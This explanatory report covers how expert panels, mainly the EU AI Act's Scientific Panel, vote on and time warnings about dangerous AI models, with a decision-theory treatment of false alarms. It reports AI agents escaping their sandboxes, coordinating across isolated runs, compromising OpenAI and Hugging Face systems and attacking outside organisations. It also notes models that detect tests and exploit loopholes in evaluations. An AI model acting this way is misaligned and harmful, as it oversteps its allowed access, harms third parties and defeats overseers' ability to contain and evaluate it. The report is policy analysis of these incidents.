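# Voting thresholds and response deadlines for expert warnings about dangerous AI models

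## What an expert warning does and how it can fail

An expert warning about an AI model is a statement by a group of specialists to a public authority that the model is or may be dangerous. Governments have long asked such groups to watch for epidemics, eruptions and financial crises, but the practice is new for AI. The European Union's AI Act provides for a Scientific Panel of independent experts to advise on and warn about general-purpose AI models. The European Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel sends its formal warning, called a *qualified alert*, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on these models.

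Anyone who sets up an expert warning panel has to decide how many members must agree before it warns, how many must take part, and how quickly the authority must respond. Warnings come late or never if the rules are too strict, but if they are too loose, the panel raises alarms over harmless models and people take its later warnings less seriously.

### The models and the dangers

A *general-purpose model* can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software and answering medical or legal questions. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The *provider* is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market.

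The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which some 30 people wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and the development of biological or chemical weapons. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from made-up information to loss of control. Systemic risks are effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. These effects can seldom be traced to one model, so a warning about a named model is poorly suited to them. The AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale dangers from the most capable models, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

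The EU's panel has started from a similar list. At its meeting on 23 November 2026, members discussed cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Experts define loss of control differently. The *International AI Safety Report* defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established, uses a wider definition in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), where it means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An episode that ended after some weeks could meet the UN definition but not the report's. Two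 panel members could therefore agree on every fact and still vote differently, unless the draft warning states exactly which danger it concerns.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was writing about an incident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* dates the incident to between May and July 2026. OpenAI was training and testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, on cybersecurity problems. The agents bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that should have stayed separate. They also compromised parts of the systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models. No human directed the individual steps.

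### Formal warnings, open letters and speeches

Experts can warn without any procedure. In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award laureate and co-chair of the UN panel, told the UN Security Council that AI companies admit catastrophic risks, and called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). An open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of government, asked for full enforcement of the EU's frontier AI rules. Its backers were three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

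Experts can make statements like these quickly, and Bengio did not need any colleague's vote. But nobody has to answer them, and they are a poor measure of what experts think. People who disagree with an open letter don't sign it, so the signatures show how many people agree but not how many refused. A vote in a panel of fixed size also counts the refusals.

The UN panel's brief on the OpenAI incident falls somewhere in between. An official body issued it, but it contains no recommendations and no estimate of the probability of severe loss of control, so no authority has a proposal to accept or reject.

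A formal warning obliges its recipient to respond. Lawmakers wrote in the AI Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, that qualified alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the AI Office to evaluate each alert and then either launch one of the measures in the Act or close the alert. The number of expert votes needed to issue an alert should be set with care because an alert may lead to an inspection of the provider.

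### Four outcomes, and delay

A panel either warns or stays silent, and the model either is or is not dangerous in the way the warning states (or would have stated), which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The model is dangerous in the way stated | The model is not dangerous in that way |
|---|---|---|
| **The panel warns** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **The panel stays silent** | Missed warning | Correct silence |

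After a false alarm, the provider loses sales, its customers lose a service, and the panel loses some credibility. A missed warning leaves people exposed to the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma": acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society unprotected.

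A panel can rarely be certain in time, so it needs an *evidence bar*, the probability of danger above which a warning is worth issuing. Where the bar should lie depends on how bad a missed warning is compared with a false alarm. Here too, experts can agree on the science and still vote differently. Suppose two members both put the chance of danger at one in five. If one thinks a missed warning is twice as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks it is twenty times as bad, the first will vote against a warning and the second will vote for one.

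The table also assumes that someone finds out which column a model belonged in, which can be hard even after an accident. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) that the UN panel was wrong to treat the OpenAI incident mainly as a failure of model alignment (the model's goals diverging from those of its makers) rather than a failure of corporate oversight. If they are right, a warning about the model's goals would have been about the wrong danger, even though the break-in was real. Anyone who later scores a panel's record will face disputes like this.

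The table leaves out a third way to fail, which is that a correct warning can come too late to be useful. *Delay* is the time from the first usable sign of danger to a protective measure. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the clearest example. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that nobody can recall them after release. A warning can therefore prevent the harm only if it comes before release, and even a day later it can only help people prepare.

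Delay also trades off against the other two errors. A panel that gathers more evidence before voting will probably make fewer of those errors, but it will issue its correct warnings later.

### From the first sign to a protective measure

Seven steps lie between a danger and a remedy, and a different rule governs each.

| Step | What has to happen | What governs it |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | Someone notices behaviour that points to danger | Monitoring and incident-reporting duties |
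| Proposal | An expert proposes a warning | The right to put a warning on the agenda |
| Access to evidence | The panel obtains records or tests the model | The threshold for requesting evidence |
| Vote | Members decide whether the danger is probable enough | Evidence bar, voting threshold, quorum |
| Transmission | The panel sends its reasoned warning | Requirements of form and completeness |
| Official decision | The authority chooses what to do | Response deadline, and any duty to give reasons |
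| Protective measure | The provider or the authority fixes, restricts or withdraws the model | The authority's legal powers |

The early signs of the OpenAI incident all appeared inside the company's systems, which an outside panel cannot see, so no voting rule could have revealed them. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first unexpected activity to May 2026, when agents used Artifactory, a store for software packages, to communicate with one another. In early July, agents compromised the store and caused an outage. They then used a separate, previously unknown flaw in it to leave their test environment and reach Hugging Face. The start of the delay is debatable, because OpenAI could have acted on the sign in May, while outside experts had nothing to act on until the incident became public in July.

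Once experts know of a sign, one of them has to propose a warning. In the EU, any panel member may begin preparing an alert on their own initiative. The panel then needs evidence, which can take a long time to arrive. On 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete but gave no timeline, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, were able to investigate on site for six days. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) summarises their account, which describes roughly 700 agents that found a way round their isolation from one another and coordinated. A panel that had voted before such an investigation would have known far less about the incident. A request for documents burdens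 a provider less than a warning does, so a panel can reasonably require fewer votes for it. Under the EU's rules, one third of the members can authorise a request, while a warning takes more than half.

For the vote itself, five terms matter:

- The *voting threshold* is the number or share of votes that a warning needs.
- A *majority of members* is more than half of everyone on the panel, so that an absent member counts as a no. A *majority of votes cast* is more than half of those who vote, and absent members do not count.
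- A *supermajority* is any threshold above one half, such as two thirds.
- The *quorum* is the number of members who must take part for the vote to be valid.

The voting rule can determine whether experts issue a warning, even when their opinions and the evidence stay the same. Suppose that 40 of 60 members vote and 25 of them favour a warning. The warning passes if it needs a majority of votes cast. It fails if it needs a majority of all members, which is 31 votes, or two-thirds of votes cast, which is 27. If the quorum is 45, the vote does not count.

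Vote totals can also mislead when experts share data or training, because those experts tend to be right or wrong together. This tendency is called *correlated judgement*. If all 25 supporters relied on the same company report, an error in it would make them all wrong, so their agreement carries little more weight than one careful reader's opinion.

After the vote, the panel sends its warning to the authority, which must decide what to do before a *response deadline*. In the EU the limit is two weeks from receipt of a complete alert, so an incomplete alert does not start the clock. Some systems add a duty to *act or explain*, which means the authority must either follow the warning or give its reasons for not doing so. Neither rule provides the staff to do the work. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person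 team* (Stan, 2026), and a small unit under a short deadline may close alerts that it has not had time to examine.

The last step depends on legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But those powers may not reach every case. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) questions whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment, which is where the Hugging Face intrusion began.

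The EU's panel held a special meeting on 9 October, more than four months after the first odd activity in May. It has since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents, but such requests do not protect anyone on their own. The requests were the AI Office's own, so these dates do not show how long the alert procedure takes. They do suggest that much of the delay can build up before a panel has anything to vote on.

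### What other fields can teach, and where they differ

AI panels are so new that there is almost no record for judging their voting thresholds or deadlines, but other fields do have such a record. In public health, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a *public health emergency of international concern* (PHEIC), a formal global alert, after hearing from a committee of experts. Volcanologists and seismologists advise officials on when to warn or evacuate a population. In finance, central-bank committees vote on interest rates under uncertainty, and risk boards warn governments about dangers building up in the banking system.

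Warnings in these fields are hard for the same reasons as AI warnings. The worst events are rare, so nobody can tune a rule by trial and error over a few years. Experts often disagree about what the signs mean. Alarms are also disruptive, since an evacuation empties towns and a health emergency can interrupt travel and trade. Interest-rate votes are a partial exception because they are frequent, but this also makes them a good record of how expert committees behave. The UN panel instead looked to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity for lessons on incident reporting and layered safeguards. One of its members, Qinghua Lu, cautioned that those practices may not be enough as agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

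The comparison has limits, mainly because a frontier model has an owner. The provider holds most of the evidence about the model and, as the *International AI Safety Report* observes, has incentives to keep important information proprietary, whereas seismologists run their own instruments. Public health and finance are closer comparisons because governments can hide outbreaks and banks can hide losses, though supervisors can usually demand to see a bank's records. Ownership also has an advantage, since a provider can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, which is not possible with a natural hazard such as a volcano.

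An AI panel's track record is harder to judge than that of volcanologists. An evacuation does not stop an eruption, so everyone later sees whether the volcanologists were right. If a provider withdraws a model after a warning, the harm may never occur, and a correct warning then looks much like a false alarm.

Unlike volcanoes, models can also behave differently when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a reassuring test result is weaker evidence of safety than a quiet seismometer.

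Finally, AI models change within months, whereas a volcano's records stay relevant to its next eruption for decades. In the year before the *International AI Safety Report* appeared in February 2026, the length of coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete rose from under ten minutes to about half an hour, measured by the time a human programmer would need. If a panel takes six months to reach a vote, the provider may already have replaced the model, and nobody may have run the same tests on its successor.

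## How the EU's Scientific Panel issues a warning

Article 90 of the AI Act is the legal basis for qualified alerts. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2025/454 sets the detailed rules, including how many votes an alert needs and how long the AI Office has to deal with it. By early December 2026, six months after the panel's appointment, the Commission had not reported any alert, so the text of these rules is still the best guide to how they would work.

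### The panel and the office it warns

The regulation limits the panel to 60 members. At least four-fifths of them must be nationals of EU countries or of the other countries in the European Economic Area, and no country may have more than three. Their experience covers frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. Members sit in a personal capacity and may not delegate their responsibilities, so an absent member cannot send a substitute. They may not work for a provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

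The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly provide the panel's secretariat. The secretariat proposes the panel's rules of procedure and must agree to them before the members can adopt them by majority. The AI Office therefore helps set the rules for voting on the warnings it receives. It cannot use this role to block an alert, because the regulation fixes the minimum number of votes and gives the AI Office no veto. But members would need the secretariat's consent to adopt, for example, a faster voting procedure for emergencies.

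### Starting an alert

For most of the panel's tasks, the Commission chooses which members do the work after consulting the chair. It may appoint a *rapporteur*, who leads the task, and two contributors. But any member may decide at any time to prepare an alert, even if the chair, the secretariat and the Commission would prefer to wait.

However, nobody has to pay that expert, because the regulation provides for payment only when a rapporteur or contributor carries out a task that the AI Office has requested. Most of the members work in academia, according to the European Commission's page on the panel, and would have to fit an alert around their other duties. This probably makes missed and late warnings more likely, even with a low voting threshold, because members may not have time to write the draft.

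Three or more members can request a hearing to gather outside evidence from companies, researchers or civil-society groups. The chair may then ask the secretariat to organise one. The Commission must publish the list of participants and the conclusions, so hearings are a reasonable way to learn about a general type of risk but a poor way to examine confidential evidence about one model.

### Getting documents from the provider

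The panel has no power to demand documents from a provider directly. It has to go through the AI Office, in four steps:

1. A rapporteur drafts a request, and at least one third of the members (20 of 60) authorise it. The request must show that the rapporteur cannot do the task without the information, and that it asks for no more than the task needs.
2. The AI Office has two weeks from receipt of the complete request to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons.
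3. If the AI Office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which then sends a formal request to the provider.
4. The rapporteur signs a declaration on how the information will be used and protected. The AI Office can still withhold the documents if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

An expert has an unconditional right to start an alert, but one who does so alone may be unable to gather evidence for it. Only a rapporteur can request a company's documents, and members cannot appoint themselves as rapporteurs. The regulation is inconsistent about who appoints them. Article 7 gives the job to the Commission, while Article 15 refers to an appointment by the secretariat. On either reading, an expert seems to need an official appointment before requesting documents.

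The access rules also limit what can be inferred from the final vote. Only the rapporteur and the contributors may read what the provider sends, and only for a limited time. With two contributors, three people see the documents. Even if all three favour an alert, it needs 28 more votes from members who must rely on their colleagues' account of the documents. Those 28 can judge whether the reasoning is coherent, but they cannot independently check the evidence. A good argument for the restriction is that a provider would be more reluctant to give security details to 60 people than to three. A second small group could read the same documents separately and report to the full panel, which would add independent judgement while keeping access limited.

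### The legal test

The panel may issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" one of two things, as artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises Article 90.

One ground for a warning is that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. Members have to be able to describe the danger and connect it with a particular model, so a general worry that models are becoming too capable is not enough. "At Union level" means that the danger must matter for the EU as a whole. An incident confined to an American company's own servers might not qualify unless it showed that Europeans were exposed to the same danger.

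The other ground for an alert is that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 for posing systemic risk. A model meets them if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below that level, based on features such as its number of parameters or users. An alert on this ground can lead to a designation, after which the provider must assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

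Some of these grounds are easier to verify than others. Experts can estimate training compute from hardware and training time, and someone with access to the company's records can check the estimate. It is much harder to determine whether a model is likely to help someone attack a power grid. A mistaken classification also harms a provider less than a public claim that its model is dangerous. The regulation requires the same number of votes for both kinds of alert, although it could reasonably require fewer for a classification alert.

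"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof. Members do not need to believe that the model is probably dangerous. The law attaches no probability to the phrase, so members could require a 5% or a 30% chance that the model is dangerous without misreading the law.

The Scientific Panel can issue a warning on suspicion, but the Commission needs firmer grounds for some of the measures that can follow. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". This division is sensible if the evaluation does not take too long, because the public remains exposed to any risk in the meantime.

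The alert must give a contact point for the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's justification. A few well-prepared members could probably meet these modest requirements in days if they already had the evidence.

### The vote

An alert needs the support of "at least a simple majority of the members". With all 60 seats filled, that is 31 votes, however many members attend. The preamble to the European Commission's regulation gives the possible consequences for the provider as the reason for this requirement.

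The words "at least" leave some doubt about whether the threshold of 31 is fixed. The panel may add "more specific procedures" in its own rules. It clearly cannot set the threshold below a majority, but it is debatable whether it could set a higher one, such as two thirds for an alert that calls for a model's withdrawal.

The panel's rules must also cover voting by *silence procedure*, a common method in EU bodies in which the chair circulates a text and treats it as adopted unless members object by a deadline. This could matter more than the choice between 31 and 40 votes. Members who are too busy to reply help an alert pass if silence counts as consent, but help defeat it if the panel uses the procedure only for routine business. The phrase "a decision by at least a simple majority of the members" fits better with requiring 31 members to actively vote yes, but it does not settle the question.

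The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the rules of procedure without undue delay. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, contained the members' biographies and declarations of interest but no rules of procedure. Uuk reported that the Advisory Forum, a separate body that represents companies and civil society, adopted its own rules on 16 November. Until the secretariat publishes the Scientific Panel's rules, providers and the public cannot tell whether members can vote on an alert by email overnight or must wait for a meeting.

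### Two weeks to respond

The panel sends the alert through a secure online interface, which must also let it correct, modify or withdraw an alert. When evidence is changing quickly, members may be more willing to warn early if they can correct mistakes later. The regulation does not specify how many votes a withdrawal requires.

The AI Office has two weeks to decide on an alert, starting once the alert is complete. If it asks for more information before deciding, the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives, so the two weeks can in effect restart. The AI Office must then either launch at least one of the measures in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act or close the alert.

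When the AI Office refuses a request for documents, it must notify the panel and state its reasons. The article on alerts has no matching duty, so 31 experts could warn that a model is dangerous and learn only that the AI Office had closed the file. The alert procedure is therefore not fully an act-or-explain rule. The regulation also attaches no consequence to missing the two-week deadline. The alert does not take effect automatically or pass to a higher authority.

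If the AI Office decides to act on an alert, it first informs the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. After consulting the panel's chair, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measures. The experts have no role in reviewing a decision to close an alert.

### What the AI Office can do after an alert

The three articles cover measures of very different weight.

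| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | What changes for the public |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information from the provider | Nothing immediately |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with the help of outside experts if it wishes | Nothing immediately, though the results may justify stronger steps |
| 93 | Ask the provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The danger may fall or the model may disappear from the market |

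The AI Office meets its deadline by launching any one of these. A letter asking the provider for documents would be enough. The deadline therefore limits how long an alert can go without a decision, but it does not guarantee that anyone will be safer when the two weeks end.

Suppose a rapporteur needs company documents before the panel can vote. The AI Office takes its full 14 days to process the request, the provider takes 30 days to answer, and the panel takes 7 days to read the rapporteur's summary and vote. If the AI Office then takes its full 14 days to respond to the alert, the process has lasted 65 days. The regulation limits only the AI Office's 28 days. The first measure may then be another request for information, which would take more time. If members already have strong public evidence, they can skip the document request, and the process could take 21 days.

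### How the rules changed before adoption

The Commission published its draft of the regulation on 18 October 2024 and took comments until 15 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on European Commission draft implementing regulation*. The final version, which the Commission adopted on 7 March 2025, lowered the voting threshold and introduced deadlines.

The draft required a "qualified majority" of panel members to support an alert. *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, describes this as a weighted majority but does not give a fraction. In many committees a qualified majority is two thirds, which would mean 40 votes in a panel of 60. On that assumption, an alert needs nine fewer votes under the final rule.

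The institute argued mainly that a qualified majority was too high a bar for a warning, because an alert does not automatically lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk. It feared that the panel would fail to pass on information about serious dangers for lack of votes. It also expected a simple majority to reduce deadlocks and shorten deliberations, which it considered important in a market where models change quickly.

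This argument is strong when a warning leads to a request for documents and weaker when it has worse consequences for the provider. A company could lose customers over a leaked alert before the AI Office had checked anything. The Commission evidently gave some weight to that risk, since the preamble cites the implications for providers as the reason for requiring a majority at all. The institute's claim about speed is also less certain than it looks. Finding nine more supporters need not take long if the evidence is clear, and if it is unclear, members will spend the time arguing about it under either rule. A lower threshold helps most when between half and two thirds of the members are persuaded and the rest will not change their minds.

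The institute also argued that lowering the threshold to a simple majority would not give control to experts from outside Europe. It proposed keeping at least one of the 60 seats for each country in the EU and the European Free Trade Association, which it calculated would leave 29 seats open. Even if experts from outside Europe filled all 29, they could not issue an alert without European support.

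The deadlines address a complaint from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human-rights organisation. In its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), ICCL pointed out that the draft set no time limit for the AI Office to grant or refuse the panel's requests. It asked for a limit and for the decisions to be published with reasons. It also asked the Commission to delete the references to trade secrets, because panel members already have a legal duty of professional secrecy.

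The two organisations obtained the changes that made alerts easier to issue and quicker to process, but not those that would have let the public see what happened to an alert.

| Issue | What the replies asked for | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for an alert | Simple majority (Future of Life Institute) | At least a simple majority of members |
| Time limit for the AI Office | A maximum period for the panel's requests (ICCL) | Two weeks for requests and two weeks for alerts |
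| Publication of alerts | Publish them without identifying the model or provider (Future of Life Institute) | Alerts are not on the list of documents to be published |
| Publication of the AI Office's decisions | A public summary after each alert (Future of Life Institute); decisions on requests, with reasons (ICCL) | No duty to publish either; reports on requests go to the AI Board |
| Trade secrets | Remove the references (ICCL) | References remain |

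The replies may not have caused the matching changes in the final text, because member states also commented on the draft through a committee. If the AI Office publishes neither the alerts nor its responses, researchers cannot count false alarms or measure delays, and the Commission will struggle to show that 31 was the right number.

### The first test: the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

The panel had its first real case within weeks of its appointment. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

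| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | First unexpected agent activity inside OpenAI |
| 1 June | The Commission announces the panel's members |
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief |
| 9 October | The EU panel holds a special meeting |
| By 14 October | The AI Office sends requests for information to both companies |
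| 23 November | The EU panel holds its second regular meeting |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings may open in December or January |

The panel did not yet exist when the first sign appeared, and the office that would have received an alert in July could not yet enforce the rules. The voting threshold therefore cannot fairly be blamed for anything that happened before August.

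The special meeting covered the loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring newer models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, took part. On the same day, she called the EU's existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

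The AI Office wrote to the companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which recounts reporting by Euronews. The European Commission says the questions cover every time a model breached containment, any effects on the EU, and the changes the companies had made to their risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor, as Uuk noted. Under the test in Article 90, information about effects in Europe would help show whether the risk exists at Union level, and a list of breaches would help show whether it is concrete.

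Panel members contributed some of the questions after their special meeting. The first letters had gone out by 14 October, so the members either supplied their questions within about five days of the meeting or contributed to later letters. They did not use the formal procedure for obtaining documents, which would have required 20 votes and up to two weeks of processing. The informal route was probably quicker, but the regulation's access rules do not entitle panel members to read the replies. Those rules apply to information that the Commission seeks at the panel's request, and these letters were the AI Office's own.

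There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert. The Commission's account of the November meeting mentions none and describes the members as still scoping their initial work on evaluations and the main categories of risk. In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, Stanciuc reported. The panel could still have issued an alert confidentially, because the regulation does not require alerts to be published and a request for information can follow one. But that would be surprising if, as the Commission's account suggests, the panel was still choosing its topics.

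An alert might have added little in this case. If the members had voted for one on 9 October, the AI Office would have had until 23 October to respond, and the letters it had sent by 14 October would have been the kind of measure required. The formal procedure matters more when the AI Office has not noticed a danger or does not want to pursue it. In autumn 2026, by contrast, there were headlines around the world and a vice-president of the Commission attended the meeting. The absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that 31 votes is too many.

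In October, lawyers were disputing whether the AI Act covers accidents during testing, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Act exempts research activities, but people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers who doubt this are right, even a unanimous alert about such an incident might not give the AI Office any power to act. The panel could avoid the problem by warning about a version of the model already on the market, but it would then need evidence that the released version poses the same danger.

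### The UN panel's brief on the same incident

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its view of the OpenAI incident 18 days before the EU panel's special meeting. The UN panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and its secretariat supports the scientific work without directing it, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). This independence is part of why it could move quickly. It released the brief as an advance unedited version, in time for the gathering of world leaders at the General Assembly.

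The announcement attributes the findings to the whole panel and gives no vote count, so readers cannot tell whether all 40 members endorsed every finding or a smaller group wrote the brief and the others did not object. With an EU alert, the AI Office would at least know that 31 people had supported it, or had not objected if the panel counts silence as support.

The UN panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Its work informs the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for governments, and neither OpenAI nor any government has to answer the brief. Its members are therefore freer to discuss how the same mechanisms might lead to graver harm in more capable agents, without having to show that a particular model posed a concrete risk to a particular territory. The same passage in an EU alert might give the AI Office a reason to ask for more information and pause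 the response deadline.

Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and is also a member of the EU's, so an EU alert that followed a UN brief on the same incident would not be a fully independent opinion. He has only one of the EU panel's 60 votes, but the other members can also read the UN brief, which makes the two panels' judgements more likely to be correlated.

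## Weighing a false alarm against a missed warning

Article 90 sets no minimum probability of danger, so each member of the EU's panel has to decide how much evidence to require. In decision theory, that threshold depends on how the harm from a false alarm compares with the harm from a missed warning. Weather forecasters have long used this method, and their experience shows where it goes wrong.

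### Deriving the evidence bar

Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous in the way the draft warning states, and let *C* be the loss from a false alarm. Let *L* be the net loss from a missed warning, which is the harm a warning would have prevented minus the loss the warning itself would have caused.

If the panel warns, the expected cost of error is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it stays silent, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. Warning is the better choice when

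*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The evidence bar is therefore *p\** = *C* / (*C* + *L*). Only the ratio of *C* to *L* matters, so members need not put either in euros. They can ask how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed warning. The bar is 33% for a member who thinks a missed warning is twice as bad as a false alarm, and about 5% for one who thinks it is twenty times as bad.

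Meteorologists usually write the bar as *C*/*L*, with *L* as the whole loss, because people who take precautions pay for them whether or not the storm comes. The two versions give the same answer. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the ratio to Aesop's fable. Each call costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 each, or $60 in total, and a wolf that takes three sheep costs them $600, so the boy should call once he thinks a wolf is 10% likely. As many as nine calls in ten could then be false. A high share of false alarms can therefore come from a sensible bar and doesn't prove that the experts were careless.

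For an AI panel the bar depends heavily on what the warning leads to. The costs below are assumptions, in arbitrary units.

| What the warning leads to | *C* | *L* | Evidence bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inquiry | 1 | 50 | 1/51, about 2% |
| Withdrawal of the model | 20 | 50 | 20/70, about 29% |

An inquiry uses some of the provider's staff time, whereas a mistaken withdrawal deprives customers of a useful service. *L* also depends on how much of the harm the warning would prevent. If an inquiry would prevent only half of it, *L* falls to 25 and the bar rises to about 4%.

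A qualified alert falls between the two rows because the same vote can lead to either a letter or a withdrawal. If one false alert in ten led to a withdrawal, the average harm from a false alert would be 1 + (0.1 × 20) = 3, and the bar would be about 6%. The panel can set a lower bar if the Commission checks alerts more carefully before acting on them.

Choosing the wrong bar can be expensive even when the experts are good. Keith and Mason, in *The Value in Probabilities for Aerodrome Forecasts*, studied Australian forecasters who warn airlines of poor visibility and low cloud. These warnings determine how much fuel an aircraft carries. For a flight from Singapore to Melbourne, Qantas put the cost of a false alarm at $1,390 and of a missed warning at $10,535, which makes the best bar 11.7%. The Melbourne forecasters were in effect warning at about 2%, and their errors cost an average of $231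 per flight, against $128 at the best bar. An approximately correct bar of 7% would have captured most of the saving, bringing the cost down to $135.

For a short flight from Sydney to Melbourne, however, the best bar was 0.8%. No single yes-or-no forecast could suit both flights, so Keith and Mason recommend giving airlines the probability. An AI panel could likewise state its estimate in the alert and let the AI Office compare it with a different bar for each measure.

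### Where to draw the line

Members estimate *p* from test results, incident reports and company documents, none of which perfectly separates dangerous models from safe ones. *Signal detection theory* describes this problem with two overlapping bell curves, which show how alarming the evidence tends to look for safe models and for dangerous ones. The panel chooses a cutoff and treats a model as suspect if its evidence looks more alarming than that.

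The *hit rate* is the share of dangerous models that fall beyond the line, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of safe models that do. The distance between the peaks of the curves, written *d′*, measures how good the evidence is. Moving the line lowers one kind of error but raises the other, so lowering both requires better evidence, which pushes the curves apart.

Suppose a set of tests catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the scores of safe and dangerous models follow bell curves of equal width, the centers of the two curves are about 2.6 standard deviations apart, a distance called *d′*. A stricter threshold for flagging a model could cut the false alarm rate to 1%, but the same tests would then catch only 59% of dangerous models. A looser threshold could catch 99% of dangerous models but would flag 41% of safe ones.

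Experts with the same skill can differ in how likely a danger must be before they issue a warning. Keith and Mason compared pairs of forecasters in three Australian offices and found large differences in caution within each pair. Some of the disagreement on a panel will come from such differences, and more data will not remove it. Members could at least discover it by writing down how probable they think the danger is before they vote.

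### Why most flags are wrong when danger is rare

The hit rate is the probability that a dangerous model is flagged. A panel needs to know the probability that a flagged model is dangerous, which also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all models that are dangerous.

If 2% of 1,000 models are dangerous, tests with a 90% hit rate catch 18 of the 20 dangerous ones. If the tests also wrongly flag 10% of the 980 safe models, they produce 98 false alarms. Only 18 of the 116 flagged models, or about 15.5%, are dangerous.

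That figure is well above the 2% bar for an inquiry and well below the 29% bar for a withdrawal, so one flag justifies asking questions but not taking the model off the market. The table shows the total cost of errors per 1,000 models for each of the three lines, using the costs assumed above.

| Line | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Flags that are right | Cost if a flag opens an inquiry | Cost if a flag withdraws the model |
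|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 99% | 41% | 5% | 410 | 8,000 |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 15.5% | 200 | 2,100 |
| Strict | 59% | 1% | 55% | 420 | 600 |

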